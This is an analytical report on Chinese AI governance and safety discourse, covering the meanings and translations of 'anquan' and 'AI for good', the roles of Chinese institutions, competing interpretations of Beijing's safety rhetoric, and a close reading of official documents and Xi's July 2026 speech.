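# Chinese AI Governance and Safety Discourse: "AI for Good" and International Safety Agendas

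## Background: the words, the actors and three interpretations

Chinese officials describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that countries should develop "for good", share with poorer states and keep under human control. "For good" translates *xiangshan* (向善), literally "towards the good"; in 2026 officials usually say *xiangshang xiangshan* (向上向善), officially translated as "for the positive, for good". Officials call this sharing "capacity building", meaning training, infrastructure and technology that help developing countries (the Global South, in diplomatic language) to use AI. The language of human control responds to a fear among AI researchers in several countries that people might one day be unable to direct or stop very capable systems.

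Western governments have signed documents that use much the same vocabulary. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined the United States, the European Union and others in a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Specialists on China disagree about whether officials in Beijing mean the same things by these words as their counterparts in London, Brussels or Washington, and whether they act on what they signed. Part of the disagreement concerns a single noun.

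### One word for safety and security

English speakers distinguish safety (protection against faults) from security (protection against attackers). The Center for AI Policy draws roughly this distinction in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) and notes that Chinese speakers use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), he warns that *anquan* can therefore refer to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of AI models, or the policing of politically sensitive content.

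A clear case of the "safety" sense dates from July 2024, when Communist Party leaders, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. They put the call in a passage on disaster relief and emergency response, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan infers from this placement that they had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though he is less sure which dangers.

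The first AI rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, used *anquan* in the sense of "security". They covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations. The CAC wanted the evaluations to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights, and was not worried about AI systems malfunctioning or disobeying instructions. Chinese law treats political security, the protection of Party rule and the state system, as part of national security, so a chatbot that criticises the Party can count as an *anquan* problem in the sense of a national security problem.

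"Controllable" has a similar double meaning. It can refer to an operator's control over a machine or to China's sovereign control over the technology. For years senior leaders repeated that AI must be safe/secure, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and sovereign control.

Translators of *anquan* have to choose between "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, avoids the choice by writing "safety/security". Official translators switch between the two. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, used "safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* and "security" in the framework's opening principle, though the Chinese has *anquan* in both places. When Xi Jinping raised AI with Donald Trump in November 2026, Global Times' *Xi meets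 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that he spoke of "safety risks", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported "security risks". An English reader could take the first as a remark about unreliable machines and the second as a remark about hackers. Usage of the English terms is changing too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

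According to Sheehan, the meaning of *anquan* in AI has also changed within China. In the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), he said that Party leaders used to mean ideological security, political stability and content control, but that some policy documents had begun to use the term for catastrophic risks in the year before the interview. He said the newer sense does not include deepfakes, which remain a matter of compliance with the CAC.

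### Who speaks for China

The Chinese bodies that speak most often to foreigners about AI are mostly not the ones that write China's AI rules, so a quotation attributed to "China" means little unless the reader knows who said it.

Xi, who is both general secretary of the Party and president, sets the line together with the Central Committee and its smaller Politburo. A principle carries more weight once they endorse it. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms, including that AI should always be under human control. Sheehan classes that text as soft law from a single ministry and says it did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi put almost the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, which gave them the top leadership's backing. When Colville asked Sheehan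 how well Xi and his colleagues understand the technology, he said that outsiders don't really know.

The foreign ministry publishes China's diplomatic texts on AI and comments on the news. Its comments can be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere in the system. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. A ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that these replies focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei wrote about China and barely addressed his proposal to slow down. They found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy advisers about his motives and the feasibility of a slowdown,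 but in conversation some influential advisers showed interest in pacing as one possible response to frontier risks.

State media differ in rank. Xinhua, the state news agency, carries the authorised account of what Xi said, as in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). People's Daily is the newspaper of the Central Committee, so it mattered when it published a piece after the Third Plenum calling for research into "frontier safety technology". China Daily is written for foreign readers.

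The CAC has direct power over companies. Developers must register a public chatbot with it before launch, and entrepreneurs in Shanghai told Sheehan in 2024 that its staff kept testing models and changing, week by week, what counted as unacceptable content. Colville places the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and place TC260 under it. TC260's frameworks are not binding, but they tend to become standards. Four months after the first framework came out in September 2024, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.

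The CAC shares influence over AI policy with other bodies. Officials concerned about the economy pushed back against its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, and the CAC softened them. The industry ministry has its own think tank and company alliance, and the alliance organised a safety pledge by Chinese AI firms in December 2024. Ding translated a 2025 report on AI *anquan* whose four authors came from that think tank, the alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

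Company executives dominate the American debate about AI. Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate, Sheehan writes, and academics play a larger role, sitting on government advisory bodies and helping to develop policy. The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Gao Wen, who runs a large state-backed laboratory, lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and three years later co-wrote a paper on catastrophic risks from AI as capable as people. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, to this circle. Logogram's *What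 do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the general point that not all policy comes from Xi and that such people's ideas help to frame it. Their role is advisory, however, and they have no power to give orders to companies.

### Three Western agendas

There is no single Western position for Chinese policy to match or miss. At least three agendas compete, sometimes inside one country.

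Frontier safety is work on severe risks from the most capable models: help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. It has taken place mainly at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, the safety institutes that the British and American governments founded in 2023, and some of the laboratories that build the models. The method is to test a model for a dangerous capability, compare the result with a threshold, or red line, set beforehand, and hold the model back or add safeguards if it exceeds that threshold. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu made promises of this kind at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, treats the red lines as the core of those promises.

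The European Union regulates AI through its AI Act of 2024, which aims to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, and bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. The Act gives everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring system, as much weight as catastrophes. Sheehan described it to Colville as one horizontal law for most AI systems, with duties that rise with the level of risk. Chinese regulators instead wrote a narrow rule for each problem they perceived, such as algorithms that weakened the Party's hold on the news agenda.

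The US federal government has opposed global rules on AI since 2025. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance presented safety worries as an obstacle to winning the AI race. A year later, in New Delhi, the American delegation asked the world to adopt American chips and software. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan says little on diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation in Shenzhen in November 2026. Yet his administration has agreed to a government dialogue on AI with China. Outside government, executives and over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies were saying publicly by the summer of 2026 that safety might require slower development.

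The choice of standard therefore affects the answer. Xi's call for human control of AI and for global rules under the United Nations is close to the Bletchley text and at odds with the Trump administration's position. The CAC's requirement that chatbots keep to the Party's view of Taiwan conflicts with the freedom of expression that EU law protects, but it would be irrelevant to a tester looking for bioweapons knowledge.

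### Main dates, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: The State Council, China's cabinet, promises to take an active part in global AI governance. The academic article *Shaping AI's Future?* opens with the passage, which mentions "robot alienation and safety supervision".
- September 2021: The science ministry's expert committee publishes its norm on human control.
- October and November 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative. China and 28 other parties sign the Bletchley Declaration.
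- July 2024: The Third Plenum calls for oversight of AI *anquan*.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA at the Paris summit, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported.
- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang presents the longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- September 2025: TC260 releases version 2.0 of its framework, with new passages on weapons and loss of control.
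- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, after which the two governments agree to hold a dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign up as founders of WAICO. Xi speaks on AI governance in Shanghai.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Disputes over AI chips and export controls stay open, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

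### Three interpretations

One group of observers takes the safety language as a sign of real concern about shared risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, collected examples of this language in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI argues that Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists have consistently said since 2017 that countries must govern AI together. At Davos in January 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between states. MIRI chose the quotations because they were promising. They show that prominent people in China have often said these things in public, which some Western readers may not know, but they cannot show what the speakers would give up for safety.

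Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer have a stronger argument, because they work from documents with a domestic use. They ask whether TC260 wrote its second framework for foreigners, in which case it should be discounted as diplomacy, or for Chinese agencies and developers, in which case it more probably reflects what Chinese experts think and what regulators may do next. TC260 issued an official English translation and tied the first version to Xi's global initiative, which suggests a foreign audience. But the earlier framework had already led to domestic standards, and TC260 released the new one at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have better suited a diplomatic gesture. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the document is mainly domestic, but they caution that Beijing still weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric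 and practice", and that Chinese testing for frontier risks lags behind American testing.

This interpretation does not require goodwill. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) describes the two powers reducing risks on parallel tracks because each sees a danger to itself, without trust and probably without binding agreements. The Party also has its own motive, since an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. If this interpretation is right, concern about safety should appear where no foreigner is watching and where acting on it takes money or effort, such as in compulsory tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control, or in institutes with funding and powers. It should also persist when relations with Washington are bad.

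A second interpretation explains China's diplomacy by what China stands to gain. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls that diplomacy "largely self-serving". Xi's appeals for openness suit a country that still needs foreign chips, models and talent. On this account, his complaint about governments that invoke national security too broadly is aimed at American export controls, and offers of training to developing countries help spread Chinese standards with no regard for human or political rights.

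Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, makes a more measured version of this argument. Chinese companies spent years selling networks and surveillance equipment abroad, and Chinese diplomats are now trying to write the norms to go with them. The exports give China material power, and the diplomacy makes its state-centred way of governing AI look legitimate. Basu notes that the United States likewise shaped the rules of the early internet to suit its own values and firms. *Shaping AI's Future?* traces part of the motive to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when Chinese foreign policy moved away from keeping a low profile. AI attracted strategists who wanted China to make norms because it did not yet have established institutions, as finance had for decades.

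The argument is weakest where it infers motive from benefit, because a government can benefit from a cause that it also believes in. The interpretation still makes usable predictions. If it is right, Chinese effort should go mostly into membership, training, exports and technical standards, and safety language should be common except where it would constrain Chinese laboratories. Developing countries may accept the training but withhold their endorsement, which is roughly what Basu sees so far.

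In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, Colville argues that both sides use the same words for different things. He disagrees with Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had written that China cares about the same safety risks. His main target is Singer's reading of the December 2024 company pledge, in which Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. Colville points to a national standard for generative AI whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies behind the pledge contributed to that standard, so they knew what *anquan* meant to the regulator when they promised it. Colville concludes that political security comes first and that companies and scientists work within the limits it sets. He also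 does not consider censorship a side issue, because AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion is itself one of the catastrophes that some safety researchers fear.

The two camps are closer than the polemic suggests. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. Singer had also pointed out that the Chinese pledge lacks the red lines of the Seoul text. Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks and grants that some items in the Chinese standard match international ones. They disagree about which evidence should count. Colville goes by the rules that companies must satisfy today, while Sheehan and Singer give weight to where advisory documents are heading, arguing that Chinese regulators often turn such documents into rules. Colville also wrote before TC260 published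 its second framework, so he could not respond to its non-binding passages on weapons and loss of control. His view implies that these passages will remain non-binding, or at least secondary, while tests for political content multiply. Sheehan and Singer would expect at least some of them to become standards.

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, takes an intermediate position. He agrees with Colville that Chinese policymakers worry most about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders and chatbots that make users dependent. But he attributes their relative calm about runaway AI to a technical forecast. In his account, Chinese companies believe that rapidly self-improving AI is still far off because they have less computing power, and officials seem to share that outlook. He also sees limited signs that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats more seriously. If his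 explanation is right, attitudes could shift quickly once Chinese models improve, even if values stay the same.

All three interpretations can be true together. A computer scientist at Tsinghua may fear loss of control, a diplomat may use that fear to enter negotiations that might otherwise exclude China, and a CAC official may test chatbots for remarks about Taiwan. Sheehan allows for such a mixture when he writes that China had reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not its leaders shared the concern, since signing kept it a place in the discussions. The interpretations conflict only over how much each aim matters and which takes priority when they collide, for instance when a safety test would delay a model that economic planners want. These priorities can also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing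 aims whose balance has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong Chinese leaders believe their technology and economy to be.

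## What China's official documents say

Chinese officials have published principles or programmes on AI for foreign readers every year since 2022. The foreign ministry's list, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, has seven entries from November 2022 to September 2025, which the ministry files under its Department of Arms Control, alongside nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2026, officials published a white paper on global governance in June, and Xi gave a speech in Shanghai in July. Supporters of all three interpretations quote these texts.

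### The phrase "AI for good"

One early official use of "good" was domestic and described what Chinese users should see on their screens. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to spread "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content, and to steer their algorithms *xiangshang xiangshan* ("upward and toward good").

Diplomats gave the phrase a broader meaning. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asked all countries to adhere to "the principle of developing AI for good". The same sentence includes respect for international law and six "common values": peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Chinese diplomats use these six values for world affairs in general, so this definition of "good" has little to do with AI in particular. A month later, a China Daily commentary,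 republished as Asia News Network's *AI for good* (2023), linked the Initiative to a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for oversight. It also linked the Initiative to humanity's ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", which the Initiative has no provision for.

In 2024 the words "for all" were added to the phrase "AI for good". The theme of that year's World AI Conference, held every summer in Shanghai, was "Governing AI for Good and for all", as China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reported. Premier Li Qiang spoke there of ensuring what China Daily translated as "the benevolence of intelligence", probably another translation of *xiangshan*. The same month, the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution that contains "the principle of artificial intelligence for good for all".

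The English phrase "for good" covers two Chinese ideas, *xiangshan*, which concerns the ends that AI serves, and *puhui* (普惠), which means benefit that reaches everyone. Counting appearances of the English phrase can therefore mislead. In September 2024 China announced an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All". The bilingual text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) gives the Chinese title as 人工智能能力建设普惠计划, which contains *puhui* but not *xiangshan*. A surveillance system cheap enough for every poor country would be *puhui*, but many people would dispute that it was *xiangshan*.

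The Chinese principle is also separate from the AI for Good summit, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The 2026 edition appears as a milestone in the United Nations' *Objective 5.7*, which is about helping developing countries to gain access to AI. China shares that aim, and it wants the ITU to help set AI standards. But a paper from the summit is not a statement of Chinese policy, and Chinese officials who call for "AI for good" are not referring to the summit. (Tencent's slogan "tech for good", which uses the same Chinese word, is a company's and not the government's.)

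### From the Initiative to the Action Plan, 2023–2025

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In it, China claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system", and calls for making the technology public under open-source terms. China also proposes grading tests by level of risk and managing riskier systems more strictly. Developers are to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace it.

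Under the clauses on sovereignty, suppliers of AI must obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another state's affairs, "social systems and social order". The first rule would suit many governments. The rule against manipulation and interference also protects one-party rule from foreign criticism, depending on who decides what counts as manipulation. China also supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI and, without naming any country, opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

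Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, found in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that China's 2022 paper on AI ethics already favoured rules suited to "national conditions" and condemned the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. He reads similar later remarks by China's UN ambassador as an attack on American semiconductor controls. Sovereignty as a separate principle was new in 2023. Huang also noticed that the official English of the Initiative had "security" where earlier statements had "safety", and suggested that China might be moving away from ethics and safety towards more practical concerns. But the official translators went back to "safety" in 2024 and 2025, and the Chinese word was *anquan* all along, which counts against that inference. His broader observation has held up better. He noted that graded testing and action against terrorist misuse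 resembled what Britain, the United States and the EU were proposing, and gave them something to discuss with China.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which came out of the 2024 World AI Conference, begins with development: research, data, the training of professionals, and faster use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining. Its section on safety starts with data security and privacy, then adds graded testing, ethical review and cooperation against hacking, disinformation and terrorist use. Its new commitments include monitoring and softening the effect of AI on jobs, distributing AI infrastructure fairly, and involving the public in decisions through consultations and surveys. It makes the UN the "main channel" for global rules. It doesn't use the word "sovereignty", but it still requires foreign suppliers to respect a country's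 laws, social system, religious traditions and values. The Initiative's complaint about coercive measures is reduced to a request to "avoid technical barriers". The Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong described the declaration as an extension of the Initiative (Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*), which is fair for the principles, though the tone is milder.

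Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched the capacity-building plan at the UN in September 2024, at a meeting that China hosted with Zambia. He listed the main points in his remarks, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024). China would help build infrastructure, cooperate on models and industrial uses, train people, develop language data for AI, and share its methods for testing and regulating AI. The plan was new in making commitments that outsiders can check, though the passage on safety has no numbers or dates. China would hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, and would set up a "group of friends" at the UN to support the work.

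Wang was also blunter than the Shanghai drafters. He said that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony" and that countries that judged others only by their own values would create division. He called for a "comprehensive and balanced" approach to governance and said a selective one was unfeasible. By that standard, a summit devoted mainly to extreme risks would be too narrow, because it would leave out what most developing countries want from the discussion.

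Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning against reckless competition, at Davos in January 2025, differs somewhat from the rest of this series. Western researchers who fear a race between laboratories would recognise the concern that a country that expects to lose may skip precautions. That concern is almost absent from China's formal AI documents, which criticise competition for excluding countries through blocs, barriers and monopolies, not for encouraging haste in civilian AI. The one exception is military AI, where the 2026 white paper includes a call to prevent an arms race. A vice premier's speech abroad is an authorised statement, so Ding's warning was more than a personal opinion. But the government's next major text, six months later, called for "bold experimentation".

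The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has thirteen points, one of them on safety. The others cover industry, computing power, open-source software, data, energy, standards, public services and training. The plan has more practical detail than the Initiative. It proposes a common standard for computing power, standards for the energy and water that AI uses, and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. China also backs two new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The plan calls for technology to keep flowing across borders, but its promise covers only "non-sensitive" resources. This allows governments to hold some technology back, and the plan leaves open who decides what is sensitive.

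Point ten, on safety, contains the measures closest to the frontier safety agenda. China wants timely risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency plans, and more research on interpretability, which means being able to work out why a model produces a given output. The point on capacity building adds platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. If governments built these platforms, a safety test done in Shanghai could be accepted in Nairobi, and perhaps in London. The document does not specify what the test would look for.

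In September 2025 China followed this with its *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative*, which concerns the "deep integration" of AI into economies and societies and the use of AI to advance the UN's development goals.

### The white paper of June 2026

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), from China's State Council Information Office, covers the whole international order, from Ukraine to fisheries, and discusses AI in a few passages. It lists the misuse of AI among new security risks, names AI as a field with gaps in its rules, and calls for AI governance to "guard the red line of security and ethics", without specifying where that line is. The longest passage on AI lists China's own initiatives, in a chapter on the public goods that China supplies to the world.

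Some passages do add to the earlier texts. China now lists AI with the deep seas, the polar regions and outer space among the new domains in which it wants rules that respect sovereignty and give all states a part in governing. It also extends its call for human control to weapon systems, which it says all countries should keep under such control at all times. Its complaint about export controls has new wording, which Xi would use a month later. In a passage about trade wars, "tech wars" and unilateral sanctions, China accuses "some countries" of having "overstretched the concept of national security" to hold back the economies and technology of others. It also mentions "small yards with high walls", an allusion to the "small yard, high fence" with which American officials had described their chip restrictions.

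*China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, asks whether China will commit resources to match the ambition. The white paper gives reason to ask this about AI. It reports four billion dollars in a fund for development and cooperation among developing countries, 1.5 billion yuan for a biodiversity fund and ten million dollars more for UN Women. For AI it lists plans, workshops, a group of friends and a "Digital South" project but gives no sums, though China may well be spending money on these.

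### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi had left the presentation of the 2025 plan to his premier. In 2026 he opened the Shanghai conference in person, and his presence alone raised the standing of the subject. WAICO was established at the conference. He began his speech by asking how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and how they can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. He then gave four "observations".

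Xi's first point was about growth. He called AI a new engine of the world economy that is moving "from the digital world into the physical world", and asked countries to encourage open source and to use AI across their industries. Official texts since 2024 usually put development before risk in this way.

His second observation matters most for frontier safety. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", and that countries should take seriously both the risks inherent in the technology and those from its use. He said they need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". A British or European minister could have said most of this. In the same paragraph, after the words "in the meantime", Xi asked countries to jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's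 security above that of others.

The white paper makes clear that Xi was referring to controls on chips and other technology. By placing the complaint under risk, he presented export controls as a safety problem in their own right. A Western government can agree with the first half of his paragraph, but it cannot endorse the whole without conceding a point against American policy. Xi objects when other governments use a broad definition of national security to restrict trade, but China's own definition is also broad and includes protecting Party rule, which weakens his argument.

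In his third observation, Xi asked that AI not erode the diversity of civilisations and that "humanity's common values" shape the values of AI. AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of giving a system the right values, and ask whose values those should be. Xi's answer leaves each state room to give its own, because nearly every government can agree to "common values" and then cite "the uniqueness of cultures" as a reason to apply them differently. The concern about diversity is practical for speakers of small languages whose cultures American or Chinese models barely cover, but the same principle could also justify a chatbot that repeats a government's view of history.

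The fourth observation concerns institutions. Xi wants a global framework with broad consensus "at an early date", coordinated technical standards, and help for the Global South, to avoid "new historical injustice". Some of his wording, including on the UN, differs from earlier texts.

| Text | Human control | The United Nations | Foreign restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | talks on a new institution within its framework | "unilateral coercive measures" |
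| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | "human decision-making and supervision" | "main channel" | "avoid technical barriers" |
| Wang's UN remarks, 2024 | AI "always under human control" | "at the very center" | countries should not "erect walls, decouple or discriminate" |
| Action Plan, 2025 | "controllability" | "main channel" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| White paper, 2026 | weapon systems only | "central role" | "overstretched" national security |
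| Xi's speech, 2026 | AI "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" | "important role" | "overstretching" national security |

The type of document explains more than the date does about why China's demand for human control seems to disappear in 2025 and return a year later. The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan were issued in the name of international conferences, and both are mild about other countries' restrictions and vague about human control. When China speaks only for itself, it is sharper on restrictions, and Xi and Wang both used the full formula on human control. The change on the UN is harder to explain. A month after the white paper gave the UN a "central role", Xi called its role "important", in the same week that China gained an international AI organisation of its own. This may be a small demotion, but one adjective is thin evidence for a change of policy,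 and the Chinese text asks countries to put the UN's role into real effect, where the official English translation asks them to "recognize" it.

The phrase in the speech that interested safety researchers most is "loss of control" (失控), which appears near the end and in none of the earlier texts in the table. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly countries must hold to the right direction, the more precisely they must regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. He tied precautions to the speed of the technology but did not propose slowing it down. The official English weakens this link to "with AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must". Xi did not define "loss of control", which in ordinary Chinese can apply to anything that gets out of hand, but he probably meant it in the technical sense, since he had earlier demanded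 that AI stay under human control.

It is hard to tell how much weight officials gave that sentence. The foreign ministry's summary for foreigners, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves it out but keeps "always under human control", the attack on overstretching the concept of national security, and all the offers. A month later, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Chen Ying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote about the speech in People's Daily. Xue is among the Chinese scholars most closely associated with AI safety, but the article's title, *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), is about what China provides.

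China offers developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. It also says it will develop "application cooperation centers" with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional bodies of South-East Asia (ASEAN), the Arab states, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC), and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

Five thousand places come to a thousand a year, or fewer than ten for each developing country. The white paper reports 80,000 people trained under China's Global Development Initiative, so the programme is modest by China's own standards. MAZU is perhaps the best example of "AI for good" in the ordinary sense of the phrase, since an earlier storm warning can save lives whatever the donor's motives. Xi attached no budget to any of the offers, and none is specifically about safety, although the courses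 may include it and Wang had promised in 2024 to share testing methods. In 2026 the promises with numbers attached were again about using AI, while those about controlling it remained general.

### One sentence in two languages

Halfway through the speech, Xi described China's own record: "中国始终坚持发展和安全并重." Translated literally, this is "China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan* (安全)." The official English is "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development."

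The Chinese text ranks development and safety equally, but the English translation presents development as the context in which China cares about safety. The translators also translated the single term *anquan* as "safety and security", which makes it more prominent. Someone who reads only the English could reasonably conclude that Xi had put safety first, but the Chinese text does not support that conclusion.

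The foreign ministry's summary has the same sentence, so this was not one translator's mistake in a provincial copy. The translators also had an English equivalent, since the same ministry wrote in the English text of the 2023 Initiative that countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security". In July 2026 CGAIG, a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, used almost the same English words to describe the state of global governance.

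The newsletter Sinocism edited and published an independent translation by the AI model Claude, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Where Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions, Sinocism uses "safety" and the official version uses "security". Both are defensible. Sinocism translates *xiangshang xiangshan* as "uplifting and good", which is closer to the phrase's origin in the regulation of online content than "for the positive and for good". Xi's last sentence about AI also suggests this connection, since he hopes that AI will become a powerful "positive energy" (正能量), the term from the CAC's 2022 rules. The official English has "a mighty force".

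So the English text overstates the priority that Xi gave to safety, and that sentence is not proof of such a priority. It is unclear whether anyone meant to mislead. A provincial foreign affairs office published the two versions side by side, where any bilingual reader can compare them. The English also keeps the image that follows, in which AI is a fine horse that must gallop "with both speed and stability", and this restores much of the balance. The translators were also loose elsewhere, where they had nothing to gain. They rendered Xi's "*anquan*, reliable and controllable" as "safe, secure and controllable", omitting "reliable". The English version could have come from a translator who wanted a smooth sentence for foreign guests or from one instructed to stress safety.

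The literal wording does not show that China puts development first either. "Equal emphasis" is a slogan whose meaning depends on what the speaker thinks has been neglected. CGAIG used it to call for more attention to development, arguing that governance should not only prevent risks but also make AI accessible and affordable to more countries. A regulator facing a reckless company could use the same words to ask for more caution.

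### What the texts leave out, and what they can prove

Critics often say that official Chinese documents do not address enforcement, surveillance, independent scrutiny or capability thresholds. This is mostly true, though more so for some of these topics than for others.

The documents contain almost no enforcement provisions. The Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration call for accountability, and Xi asked for laws and emergency response, but no text creates a penalty or a body to check compliance. For industry, the declaration adds "self-discipline norms". Diplomatic statements of principle seldom include penalties in any country, so this omission is less telling than it may seem. The lack of numbers and deadlines for safety is more telling, because the texts set them for seminars, training places and weather systems.

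The documents support privacy and data security, but none limits a state's surveillance of its own citizens, which EU lawmakers would regard as a large gap in any account of AI for good. The Initiative opposes discrimination by ethnicity or belief and has a clause against the "illegal collection and use of personal information". That clause would restrain criminals and perhaps companies, but not police who are legally permitted to collect the data. The Action Plan promotes AI in "smart cities" without mentioning cameras or facial recognition.

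China's official documents only partly address independent scrutiny. They call for AI that people can "review", propose mutual recognition of safety assessments, and support the UN's scientific panel, which advises on the science but does not inspect companies. The 2024 Shanghai Declaration also promises public consultation. But the documents give outsiders no right to examine a model and do not require laboratories to publish their test results.

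The documents set no capability thresholds. The Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration have "risk levels", the Action Plan has "categorized and tiered management", and the white paper has its red line, but none names a dangerous capability or a consequence when a model reaches it, as a threshold in the sense of the Seoul commitments would require. Xi's "measures to forestall loss of control" could include thresholds, or could mean little more than content filters and an emergency hotline. An action plan on AI ethics, released in Shanghai on the day of the speech under the industry ministry's guidance, also states an aim without a limit. It calls for stronger cooperation on risk management, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

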